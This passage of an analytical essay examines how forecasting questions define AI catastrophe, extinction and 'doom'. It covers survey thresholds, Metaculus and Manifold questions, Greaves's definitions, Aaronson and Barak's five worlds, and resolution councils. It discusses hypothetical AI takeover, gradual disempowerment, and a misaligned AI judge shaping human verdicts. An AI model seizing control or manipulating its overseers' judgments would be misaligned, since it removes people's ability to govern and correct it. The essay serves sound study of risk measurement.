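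The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Even the Black Death and the Mongol conquests may not have met this threshold, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. For extinction, the organisers asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

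| AI as the cause, by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure is between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe, and about eight times theirs for extinction. Differences in values can hardly explain such large gaps on a question about counting people. The thresholds therefore showed that the two groups expected different things to happen, but they didn't help the groups agree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. It also isn't obvious which group to believe, since the institute later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk (*What did forecasters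 get right and wrong*).

The choice of threshold can change which risk ranks higher. The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive (0.38% against 0.074%).

The number 5,000 also affected the arguments. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. These replies are sensible given how the question was written, but they are mostly about the difficulty of finding the last few survivors. Under the tournament's rule, an AI that killed eight billion people but missed ten thousand in the forests would not have caused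 extinction. It would have crossed the 10% line, as would a disaster that left seven billion people alive.

### The Ragnarök chain

The *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a probability and see the community's combined forecast, includes thresholds between those two. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary by the person who developed the series in 2018, defines a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years. Near-extinction requires that fall and also a fall of at least 95% within 25 years.

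Each question after the first assumes that the answer to the previous one was yes. The value for the first question comes from Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), and the value for the last comes from a question Metaculus opened in the *Ragnarök Question Series* in 2019. Both are community forecasts from 2025, while the middle one is from 2026.

| Question | Forecasters | Community forecast | Running product |
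|---|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, before 2100? | 398 | 35% | 35% |
| If a global catastrophe occurs, will an AI failure be the cause? | 468 | 25% | 8.8% |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the population by at least 95%? | 309 | 30% | 2.6% |

The product, 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30, is roughly the chance of near-extinction from AI that these forecasts imply for this century. Near-extinction could still leave nearly 400 million people alive, which is 5% of eight billion. Forecasters on a related Metaculus question gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. Multiplying by that figure gives an extinction risk of about 0.6%. Yet when lbiii (2024) asked Metaculus users directly, in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, the community's answer was 2%. Perhaps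 forecasters think an AI that had killed 95% of humanity would be unusually likely to kill the survivors. Or the answers may be inconsistent, as only 76 people answered one question and 44 the other.

The 2.6% is a joint probability, not the probability of disaster given transformative AI. The chain starts with the damage and works back to the cause, so it doesn't include P(T). If transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and every disaster in the final row required it, the conditional probability would be about 5%. The 2.6% could fall simply because forecasters came to expect transformative AI later.

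It may also be that nobody believes the 2.6%, because different people answered each question at different times, and the answers change a lot. In about October 2024, Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* page showed the last link at 68%, which would raise the product to 6%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, multiplied older values for the first two links (33% and 40%) and got 13.2%, compared with 8.8% in the table. Forecasters disagreed widely even on a single date. Metaculus printed a range of 10% to 60% beside the 35%, which by itself would put the final product anywhere from 0.8% to 4.5%.

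Multiplying the probabilities also allows for only one catastrophe. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity in 2040 and an AI disaster killed half of the survivors in 2070, a forecaster would need to know which event the second question referred to.

### What makes a death "due to AI"

Counting deaths is fairly easy, but both the tournament and the Ragnarök chain also require someone to decide whether AI caused them. Question writers have tried several rules. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes the Ragnarök rule, which requires a disaster to result "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". The Metaculus question about 5,000 survivors uses a "but for" test, as courts do. It counts an event only if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without substantial AI involvement in the preceding year.

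The rules vary even more on Manifold, a prediction market where users write their own questions. One question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, excludes cases where people use AI only as a tool, as they might use Photoshop, but counts a campaign that humans start and an AI then largely leads. The question's author promised to resolve anything in between as "N/A", so that neither side wins.

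An AI-assisted pandemic is a hard case for a measurable threshold. A commenter who appears to be Eliezer Yudkowsky raised it under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He thought the market was most likely to resolve yes through someone using a non-superintelligent AI to build a pandemic, and he asked whether that would count.

Suppose that six people with some training in biology ask an AI system how to make a virus deadlier. They follow its advice, spend fourteen months in a laboratory without consulting it again, and release the virus. Within two years 15% of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, are dead. One could reasonably say that the deaths did not result "principally" from AI, because the six people chose the goal, did the work and released the virus. Under the "but for" test, the answer seems to be yes if they could never have made the virus alone, but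 it may still be no because the AI's advice came more than a year before the release, which may put it outside the time limit. Under the Manifold rule, the answer depends on whether the AI was a research assistant or the planner. The judges would all agree that 1.2 billion people had died, but they could still disagree about whether a forecast of AI catastrophe had come true.

A deeper problem with the "but for" test is that it depends on what would have happened without AI, which even the clairvoyant cannot see. If the six people might have found the same method in an old journal two years later, somebody has to estimate how likely that was. The test also gives an odd result when there are two sufficient causes. If another group had released an equally deadly virus in the same week without using AI, the deaths would have happened anyway, so the AI-assisted virus would fail the test.

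Forecasters seem to respond to these rules. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares a Manifold question about an AI disaster that kills at least 100,000 people before 2029 with one about a million deaths, or $100 billion of damage, before 2030. The second question had the higher probability, at 32%. The post suggests this is likely because the second question counts economic damage and includes human misuse of AI, while the first requires the AI itself to act maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. A reader of the post recalled that the success of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had affected technology companies by around a trillion dollars, and asked whether that would count as a disaster.

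Question writers could drop the cause clause and ask only how many people will be alive, but the answers would then also reflect every other danger. In a survey after the tournament, the institute told participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100, without specifying a cause. The superforecasters' median was 1%. Without that assumption, the same people's median for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225%, and Hadshar describes the difference as a more than fourfold increase. However, the superforecasters in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. The missing cause clause may therefore explain some or all of the increase, unless the respondents thought the question was only about extinction caused by AI.

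### Futures that a headcount misses

The main objection to thresholds is that they leave out futures many people would call doom. If AI rules over living and prosperous humans, for example, the number of deaths may be zero. Anna can use the tournament's extinction forecast as an estimate of the outcome she fears, but Ben can't, because it leaves out most of what he fears. The organisers avoided asking forecasters for a moral judgement, but in effect they made one when they decided what to count.

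The institute's researchers knew about this gap. When they planned a later study of AI risk, they wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. One of them said in an online discussion that, after interviews with experts, they had struggled to write satisfying resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" and especially for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The study's advisers worried about AI thought that extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the danger.

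A threshold can include harms other than deaths. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that forecasters in the same study also considered a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including very low self-reported well-being. The sceptical and concerned groups gave median probabilities of 30% and 40%, respectively. A survey of well-being would detect a miserable dystopia but probably not a comfortable one, which is the future Anna and Ben disagree about.

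A participant in the online discussion proposed testing for AI control by asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. If they could, humans have lost control, even if nobody has been hurt. The test is attractive because it measures power rather than harm, although the clairvoyant would still have trouble judging what counts as "easily".

On its own, the test would also cover a world in which people had knowingly handed power to AI systems that looked after them well. The same participant therefore added a second condition, that either nobody intended these AIs to be humanity's successors, or somebody did but the AIs turned out to be importantly misaligned. One sign of misalignment would be if the group that appointed the AIs would think in hindsight that having better-aligned AIs or keeping control would have been much better.

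The participant called it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex, but its reliance on hindsight is probably a bigger problem. The appointing group would give a verdict, much like the panel of 2100, and an AI that could easily torture the group's members could presumably also influence what they thought of it.

### Losses too slow to cross a line

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, such as misinformation, mass surveillance and cyberattacks, which together weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

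An accumulative collapse could easily kill a tenth of humanity in its final stage, but the cause clause would be harder to satisfy. For example, thirty years of AI-driven fraud and propaganda might ruin banks, courts and elections in much of the world. If the harvest then failed in several countries at once and governments couldn't organise relief, a billion people could starve. The immediate cause would be the weather, and the AI systems would have done most of their damage decades earlier, so a rule that looks back only one year might not count these deaths as due to AI.

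Kasirzadeh writes of risks crossing "critical thresholds" but doesn't set any. She says setting them would take risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating as society changes. That may be good advice for a regulator, but a forecaster needs a threshold that stays fixed until the question resolves.

The loss may also happen without a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI systems replace human labour and thought, that dependence weakens, and votes and consumer choices may matter less. Each step could look sensible to the people who take it.

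Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an end state in which humans have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to get it back. They note that people might remain numerous and prosperous. They represent human agency by a number from 0 to 1, but warn that the scale isn't calibrated and implies no universal cut-off. Suppose that officials overrule AI advice in one case out of five in 2035, one in twenty in 2045 and one in a thousand in 2060. A question writer could set the threshold at one in a hundred, but nothing in particular would happen on the day society crossed it. A low rate might also mean that the advice was good and that officials still had the power to reject it.

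Even an enormous fall in population might not meet a threshold if it is slow enough. If the number of humans shrank by 9% every five years from 2025 to 2100, the population would fall by about three-quarters, but no five-year period would contain the 10% fall that the Ragnarök series requires. The decline might also come entirely from people having fewer children, in which case there would be no unusual number of deaths to attribute to any cause.

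### Disasters that humanity survives

The opposite error is to count a disaster as doom when humanity recovers from it. If a pandemic killed 12% of the world's population, it would be among the worst events in history, but it would leave about seven billion people, who might rebuild within a few decades. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate a civilisation-scale catastrophe, C, from an existential endpoint, E, which is extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. With Q for the chance of avoiding every such endpoint after a catastrophe, their formula is:

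P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The first term covers catastrophes that lead to an existential endpoint. The second covers existential endpoints that humanity reaches without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but suppose C has a 10% chance, Q is 80%, and the second term is 5%. Then the first term is 10% × (1 − 80%) = 2%, and P(E) is 2% + 5% = 7%.

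A forecaster who used only the catastrophe threshold would report 10%, which is close to 7%, but the two figures mostly describe different futures. Of the 10 points, 8 come from worlds that avoid an existential endpoint, and of the 7 points, 5 come from worlds that never cross the threshold. Suppose governments halve the risk of catastrophe by handing far more of their decisions to AI, which raises the second term from 5% to 8%. Anyone who judged the policy by the threshold would call it a success because that forecast falls from 10% to 5%, even though P(E) rises from 7% to 9%.

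A stricter threshold would include fewer recoverable disasters. If 95% of people died, the Metaculus forecast of extinction within 20 years is 22%, which implies that humanity would probably survive at least that long. Recovery looks much less likely with fewer than 5,000 survivors. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a review of many species in which the median estimate of the smallest population that can sustain itself was 4,169. But a stricter threshold would also exclude more permanent losses, such as a world where 50 million survivors can never rebuild.

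A count at any one date also can't show that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by a given year doesn't prove that it never will. A question about irreversible collapse must therefore either stay open indefinitely or replace permanence with an arbitrary deadline, such as a hundred years without recovery.

Supporters of thresholds can reduce these problems by asking about several thresholds and publishing all the answers. The tournament already did this on a small scale. Its AI experts gave a 12% chance that a tenth of humanity would die and a 3% chance of near-extinction, so readers can use whichever figure matches their own definition of doom. Further questions could cover well-being or political control, again leaving readers to judge which outcomes are bad. This still wouldn't produce the number Ben wants, which requires a rule for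 deciding when humans have permanently lost control. The institute's researchers said in the online discussion that they would keep thinking about how to write one.

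## The view that forecasters should be asked for the verdict itself

If an interviewer asks, Ben can say how likely he thinks a bad future is without any rule for deciding when humans have permanently lost control. Supporters of this approach think people care about the number of survivors because it bears on whether the future is good, so forecasters might as well directly estimate how likely a good future is. The number of survivors doesn't show whether they are free and happy or imprisoned.

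A survey of definitions by Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, contains much of the case for this view, though she doesn't tell forecasters how to word their questions. She writes that the point of discussing existential catastrophes is evaluative, because people discuss them because of how bad they would be. She also tries to define them in terms of extinction, without any appeal to value, and finds the definition too narrow.

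### Greaves's definitions

Greaves starts with the extinction of the human species and revises the definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so she specifies that the extinction must be premature. Humans might also evolve into another species, or give way to machines that are just as intelligent and sentient, and neither need be a disaster. She arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Anyone who applies this definition to machine successors has to decide which machines are sentient, and counting the machines won't help with that.

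The repaired definition still leaves out a permanent world dictatorship and a war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence farming. It may also count extinction as bad when it isn't. If the value of a future is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents so many lives. People who judge outcomes by their effects on particular persons have a less clear reason to see such a loss in lives that never begin. Others give so much weight to suffering, or to the harm humans do to animals, that early extinction might be an improvement on their view. The threshold of 5,000 survivors avoids this dispute only because nearly everyone who reads the forecast already thinks that crossing it would be terrible.

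The next option is to define the catastrophe by the value it destroys. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that value. This definition is *ex post*, meaning it depends on how things actually turn out. Someone who could see the future and had a scale of value could apply it, but people living through a takeover couldn't, because they don't know whether the regime will last ten years or forever. The definition also has the odd implication that helping a stranger across the road was an existential catastrophe if a long chain of accidents led from there to a permanent tyranny a century later.

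Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Greaves leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future. Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. She suggests that "a large fraction" could mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

Two forecasters can agree about what happened and how good it is but disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, because one had been more hopeful than the other. For example, Farid and Grace both rate extinction at 0, comfortable life under AI rule at 20 and a free, flourishing civilisation at 100. Farid thinks AI rule and a free civilisation are equally likely, so his expected value is (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 20) = 60. Grace gives a free civilisation only a 10% chance, so hers is (0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 20) = 28. AI systems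 then take permanent control and treat people well, and the expected value falls to 20 for both of them. Farid has lost 40 out of 60, or 67%, and Grace has lost 8 out of 28, or 29%. If "a large fraction" means half, the takeover is an existential catastrophe by Farid's probabilities but not by Grace's.

Their values matter too. If Grace had rated AI rule at 5 instead of 20, her expected value would have fallen from 14.5 to 5, a loss of 66%, and she would have agreed with Farid.

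Greaves accepts that whether something is an existential catastrophe depends on the evaluator. So that the answer doesn't depend on the evaluator's mood, she uses *evidential* probabilities, the ones that the evaluator's evidence supports, whatever the evaluator believes. This would settle Farid and Grace's disagreement if one of them were being unreasonable, but not if they had different evidence, or if the same evidence allowed both opinions, which seems likely for a question about superintelligence.

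Even when people agree on the probabilities, it can be unclear which event did the damage. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent, although only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. One day the public finds out, and its estimate of the future collapses. If a catastrophe is any event that drastically lowers expected value once people take it into account, the discovery is a catastrophe, though it only revealed one. Greaves avoids this by asking what the event would cause. The same distinction, between what an event indicates and what it causes, separates P(bad | delay) from P(bad | do(delay)). Making the discovery happen wouldn't make the regime any more permanent, so the discovery is only bad news about the real catastrophe, which was the takeover.

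The date of the evaluation causes a similar difficulty. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everybody has known this ever since, the evidence in 2023 already includes it, so taking it into account again shows no loss of value relative to 2023. Greaves suggests that the evaluator use the probabilities from before the takeover. A forecasting question could specify this, but if it didn't, people born under AI rule might truthfully answer that nothing had got worse.

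Many writers, including Ord, instead define an existential catastrophe by lost "potential". Greaves thinks this amounts to expected value once made precise. If potential meant the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not reduce it. If it meant the value to expect when humanity acts as well as it can, many dictatorships would still not count as existential catastrophes, because they are frightening partly because people wouldn't act as well as they can.

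### Judge, standard and date

Farid and Grace at least shared a scale of value, but a question about whether the future is bad usually leaves open who judges, what they compare the future with, and when they judge it. The judge could be people today, the survivors, an appointed panel or a future AI model. The standard could be absolute, such as whether lives contain more good than bad, or it could be a world without transformative AI or the best future that was attainable. The date could be next year or the year 3000.

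In one possible future, AI systems take control of the world in 2045, during a war that kills 300 million people, and govern well from then on. By 2150 there are twelve billion humans, who live long, healthy lives and mostly like the arrangement. They have no say in how the world is run. The AI systems keep nearly all the resources of the solar system, and later of other galaxies, for their own purposes.

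In the first row of the table, the people of 2150 compare their lives with the poorer, sicker lives they think they would have had without transformative AI. Each later row changes one thing.

| Judge | Standard | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at the time | A world without transformative AI | 2150 | good |
| **People today, reading a description** | A world without transformative AI | 2150 | bad |
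| People alive at the time | **The best attainable future** | 2150 | bad |
| People alive at the time | A world without transformative AI | **2050** | bad |

The second row is based on the assumption that most people today value self-government more than sixty extra years of good health. In the third, even contented people can see that humanity got only a tiny part of what it could have had. In the fourth, people are judging the outcome so soon after the deaths that they are still burying the dead.

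None of the judges is obviously the right one. The people of 2150 know what their lives are like, but the AI systems that educated them may have shaped what they enjoy, and the 300 million dead can't give their view. People today are free of that influence, but they have to judge a way of life from a paragraph. Medieval peasants, given a paragraph about modern Europe, might have been appalled by the empty churches and not understood how much dentistry improves people's lives.

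The two comparative standards also require facts that nobody will have. To compare 2150 with a world without transformative AI, we have to know what would have happened in that world, and the clairvoyant can't tell us. If it would have had a nuclear war in 2060, almost any outcome would look good by comparison. The best attainable future is even harder to describe, and nearly every real future will fall short of it. An absolute standard avoids these comparisons. The world of 2150 would probably meet it, but so might a world in which people were much more miserable than they are now.

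Choosing a date still leaves some ambiguity, because judges in 2150 could rate either the world at that time or everything that has happened since 2045. Greaves gives an extreme case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and then dies. Everything is normal after 2200. The total loss could be as large as the loss from extinction, yet a judge who looked only at the world in 2200 would see nothing wrong. Greaves would consider excluding such cases by requiring the loss to be permanent, since the dangers people worry about are lasting ones.

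Four judges and three standards make twelve questions for every date, and "Will AI turn out badly?" could mean any of them.

### A "positive transition" and an "okay outcome"

Forecasters have already answered verdict questions. Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition* (2020) is about the arrival of AI far more intelligent than people. It is about as direct as a verdict question can be, and it allows plenty of time, closing on 1 January 2300. The community forecast from 415 people was 50.8%, with a displayed range of 22% to 70%. An earlier copy of the page, with 387 forecasters, showed a median of 50% and a mean of 50.1%.

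A median forecast so close to 50% could mean that nobody knows whether superintelligence will be good or bad, but the wide range of answers could also mean that forecasters define "positive" differently. A forecaster at 22% and one at 70% might expect exactly the same future but disagree about whether "positive" means an improvement on today or something near the best attainable. Several hundred people who were each quite sure of their answer could produce the same median as several hundred who had no idea.

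Read literally, the question in the title has the answer no if radically smarter AI never arrives, so the other 49.2% isn't a conditional probability of doom either. Suppose such AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2300. The chance of a positive transition, given that it arrives, would then be 50.8% ÷ 90%, or about 56%. The remaining 44% would include a neutral transition as well as a disastrous one.

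Yudkowsky was much more exacting when he set up a market on the same subject. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders assume that things go well and bet on the reason. An outcome is "okay" if existing humans don't suffer death or another awful fate, and if it achieves at least 20% of the maximum attainable "cosmopolitan value", which counts other minds as well as human ones. The maximum is what a superintelligence could achieve by correctly working out, and then doing, what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

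The market closes in 2200. The leading answer, at 17%, was that something simple "just works", such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being nice. These prices are shares of the okay futures, so they don't measure how likely an okay future is. Yudkowsky warned readers that fifteen separate stories about how things might go well can make a good outcome seem likely, which is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He also added a joke answer for anyone impressed by the length of the list, and it traded at 3%.

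Readers argued online about his standard. One asked why 20% of the maximum should be okay when 0.00002% wasn't, since the universe is so large that the smaller share could still mean human civilisation across hundreds of galaxies. This reader thought people would feel great if an AI left them that much and took the rest. Another reader called it "fairly disingenuous" to say that AI is very likely to turn out badly while counting hundreds of galaxies of humans as a bad outcome.

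A defender of the 20% line answered that both shares feel infinite from here, but that people who had the smaller one would mind missing out on a million times more. Someone else compared this to playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, and said that surviving without winning the lottery is an okay result. In what seems to be his own reply, Yudkowsky called the line "arbitrary and personal" and explained that, with things looking so bad, 20% was about where he would take what was on offer.

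The disagreement is about how value grows with the number of good lives. If a thousand times as many happy people is a thousand times as good, a share of 0.00002% is worth almost nothing compared with the maximum, and losing the rest is nearly as bad as extinction. The pension provides most of what anyone should want if the first few billion good lives matter far more than the next few trillion. No fact about AI bears on this question, but the answer can change a forecast a lot. A forecaster who gives 10% to extinction, 30% to the galactic pension and 60% to something better than Yudkowsky's 20% line would report a 40% chance of missing an okay outcome by his standard and a 10% chance by the other reader's.

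Yudkowsky made one exception to his definition. If the present civilisation collapses before anyone builds powerful AI, and a wiser one then rises and handles AI well, he would call that outcome okay even if many people now alive had died. This exception is hard to reconcile with the definition's protection for existing humans, and may show that he, too, judges particular futures before applying his definition.

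### Five Worlds of AI

The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe five futures that forecasters can choose among. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and the technology disappoints. In Futurama, AI is as important as the industrial revolution, people keep using it as a tool, and the effect is largely good. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology brings mass surveillance, unemployment and a tiny rich elite. It also removes an old protection against tyranny, the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders. In the last two worlds, AI acts on its own and far surpasses humans. It behaves like a benevolent god in Singularia and wipes people out in Paperclipalypse.

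The list is meant to cover extreme cases, and humanity could move from one world to another over time. A bigger problem for forecasters is that, as Aaronson and Barak remark, some people could call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia, much as people now disagree about whether modern capitalism is a triumph or an outrage. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson put it in Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thinks being a cyborg would be heaven, hell or neither. People can also disagree about whether a future is Singularia or Paperclipalypse. Another commenter didn't mind whether humans survived, and would have counted any future full of joyful and interesting beings as Singularia.

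Forecasters have estimated the probabilities of the five worlds on at least three online questions. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is due to resolve in 2050. Manifold's moderators will decide the answer to *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* in 2150. A nearly identical Manifold question, *Which AI future will we get?*, has the same date, but its creator will decide the answer. The values below come from copies of the three pages from July, December and May 2025, respectively.

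| | Metaculus, 2050 | Manifold, moderators, 2150 | Manifold, creator, 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| **Bad world, given no fizzle** | **47%** | **18%** | **41%** |

The last row counts AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse as bad and divides their combined probability by the total for the four worlds in which AI doesn't fizzle. This gives (24.7 + 16.5) ÷ 88.3 (47%) for Metaculus, 16 ÷ 90 (18%) for the moderators' market, and 39 ÷ 94 (41%) for the creator's. "No fizzle" is close to the arrival of transformative AI, so these are roughly values of P(bad | T). An earlier 2025 copy of the Metaculus page, with 220 forecasters instead of 230, also gives 47%, so the Metaculus result isn't a passing fluctuation.

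The platforms' different users and the century between the two dates don't seem to fully explain the gap between 47% and 18%. The creator's market has the same platform and date as the moderators' market, yet its result is 41%. The two Manifold markets give the same figures for Futurama and AI-Dystopia but differ on whether godlike AI would be kind. That difference could reflect seven months of news or a few large bets, since each market had only about 70 traders.

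Metaculus forecasters and Manifold traders divide probability differently between the two worlds where AI remains a tool, a boundary that Aaronson and Barak thought was a matter of opinion. Metaculus forecasters give AI-Dystopia 48% of the probability they assign to those two worlds, while traders on both Manifold markets give it 20%. If the Metaculus forecasters kept their expectations about technology but split the two worlds as the traders do, AI-Dystopia would get about 10.4% and the result would fall from 47% to 30%. The percentages don't show why the two groups differ. The forecasters may expect more surveillance and unemployment than the traders do, or they may expect the same mixture of cheap medicine and lost jobs but take a darker view of it.

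The date may affect this boundary in particular. People in 2050 could be in the middle of a painful adjustment that is over by 2150. Manifold's short descriptions also leave the boundary unclear, because they describe Futurama as a world of "great advances" and AI-Dystopia as one of "great harm", and a single century could contain both. One user of the Manifold market asked where "great harm" lies on a scale from an extremely addictive TikTok to a near miss with extinction. A user of the moderators' market asked whether AI that never arrives because of a third world war would count as AI-Fizzle. If it would, the condition "no fizzle" excludes some of the worst futures before anyone judges them.

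### Councils and AI models as judges

One remedy is to appoint the judge in advance. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, often relies on a "resolution council", a group that would judge questions no official source could settle. In 2050, for instance, the council might estimate what share of the economy goes to salaries. This seems workable because its members would have about 25 years of statistics that today's forecasters lack.

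The compilers were less happy with a proposed question about how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. They noted that a council could resolve it, but that using one would rather defeat the purpose, because the council wouldn't necessarily have more information than the forecasters. A verdict on the future partly resembles each case. A council in 2150 would know far more than anyone today about what AI had done, but it would have no special knowledge of whether a comfortable life without self-government is a good one.

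A council also changes what a careful forecaster should report. Ben's conditional figure was 25%, made up of 5% for extinction and 20% for AI rule over prosperous humans. But suppose he expects a council living under AI rule to call it bad only one time in ten, and the rules count extinction as bad because no council could meet. The probability that the question resolves as bad is then 5% + (0.1 × 20%) = 7%. Anna, who has nothing against AI rule, would also report 7% if she expected the same of the council, though neither of them would give that figure for the chance of an outcome they themselves consider bad.

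A user of the creator's market made the same point by predicting that, if AI-Dystopia came about, the market would be forced to resolve as Singularia. The creator had said openly that it was "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". He plans to resolve it largely by the market's own probabilities, but may overrule them if he thinks they are mistaken or manipulated. Traders therefore have some reason to bet on what other traders will believe. He also allows a split result for borderline cases, such as 60% Futurama and 40% AI-Dystopia, which few other questions do. This is sensible because the result can then reflect disagreement among the judges.

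Some questions are openly about what a judge will conclude. Metaculus (2018) has one on whether Metaculus itself will predict that AI continues to pose a global catastrophic risk by 2040, and the community gave it 85%. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* resolves on whether the median respondent in the next large survey of AI experts will put that probability above 5%. Traders gave this a 69% chance. The survey has respondents divide 100% among five impacts, from extremely good to extremely bad, so the traders are forecasting the experts' forecasts of a verdict. Both questions should have clear answers, the survey question perhaps in 2027 and the Metaculus question in 2040, but a forecaster could do well on either by studying surveys without studying AI.

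The other proposed judge is an AI. In an online discussion of questions that are hard to settle, one participant suggested that any world with AGI could be significantly better at answering them, but conceded that forecasters would then have to predict what someone smarter than themselves would think. A superintelligent judge would help with the factual half of the job, because it could reconstruct what would probably have happened without transformative AI, which no human panel could do with much confidence. But the forecaster is worried about worlds in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals, and in such a world the judge may be one of those systems.

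Another option is to store an exact copy of a present-day model and have it judge a written description of the world in 2150. Later events could not lead its creators to change its judgments, and forecasters could study it beforehand. If they showed it a hundred descriptions of comfortable AI rule and it called 70 of them bad, they would put P(judged bad | o) at 0.7. They could not test a human panel this way. But the verdict could depend on who writes the description, since "humans are free from the burden of politics" and "humans have no political rights" could describe the same constitution. The model would also have whatever opinions its developers had trained into it, and Ben has no more reason to accept those than to accept Anna's.

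A common objection to all these questions is that they poll people's values and call the result a forecast. Supporters can reasonably reply that they want to know people's values too. A government deciding whether to allow superintelligence should care that many citizens would regard comfortable AI rule as a disaster, and a population forecast would not show this. The objection is stronger against the usual practice of publishing only the final percentage. A survey could instead give everyone the same list of outcomes and ask how likely each one is and whether they would call it bad, so that readers who disagreed with the verdicts could substitute their own.

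Greaves observes that people can replace evaluative language with descriptions of the cases they have in mind, but that they rely on their own beliefs about which cases are important when they do so. A list of such descriptions should not include "AI causes great harm", because respondents would have to reach a verdict before giving a probability. "Unemployment stays above 40% for twenty years" would be suitable, although whoever chose unemployment over loneliness or lost elections has already judged what matters.

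## The view that a single probability of doom should be dropped

Forecasters can give each outcome its own probability and judge whether it is bad without combining the results into a single percentage, and some people think that publishing one does more harm than good. Some critics accept probabilities in general and object only that nobody has defined this one. Others think that even a clear question about AI wiping out humanity has no answer reliable enough to guide a government. A good definition would resolve the first objection but not the second, which is about a lack of evidence.

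### One name for many questions

*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists four things people may mean by the term. It can be the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also be the chance that we die shortly after AGI arrives, assuming it does, or shortly after superintelligence arrives, assuming it does. King says there are about ten more. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI *ever* kills us, and some people include nuclear war and climate change.

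One forecaster's answers to King's four questions can easily differ tenfold, and she could truthfully give any of them as her P(doom). Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and a 90% chance within a century. If AGI arrives, she thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of quickly following and, if it does, a 40% chance of killing everyone. She sees no such danger from AGI alone. Her probability that AI kills everyone is then 40% given superintelligence, 0.5 × 40% = 20% given AGI, 0.9 × 20% = 18% within a century, and 0.2 × 20% = 4% within ten years.

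King adds that a person's figure depends on different beliefs under different readings. Someone with a low figure for the next ten years may doubt that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can ever become AGI. Someone with a low figure given superintelligence probably thinks it will be easy to align. He also notes that a person's own reasoning can suggest a different figure from the one they reach after considering other people's opinions. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put his own impression above 50% but his overall estimate at 10 to 20%.

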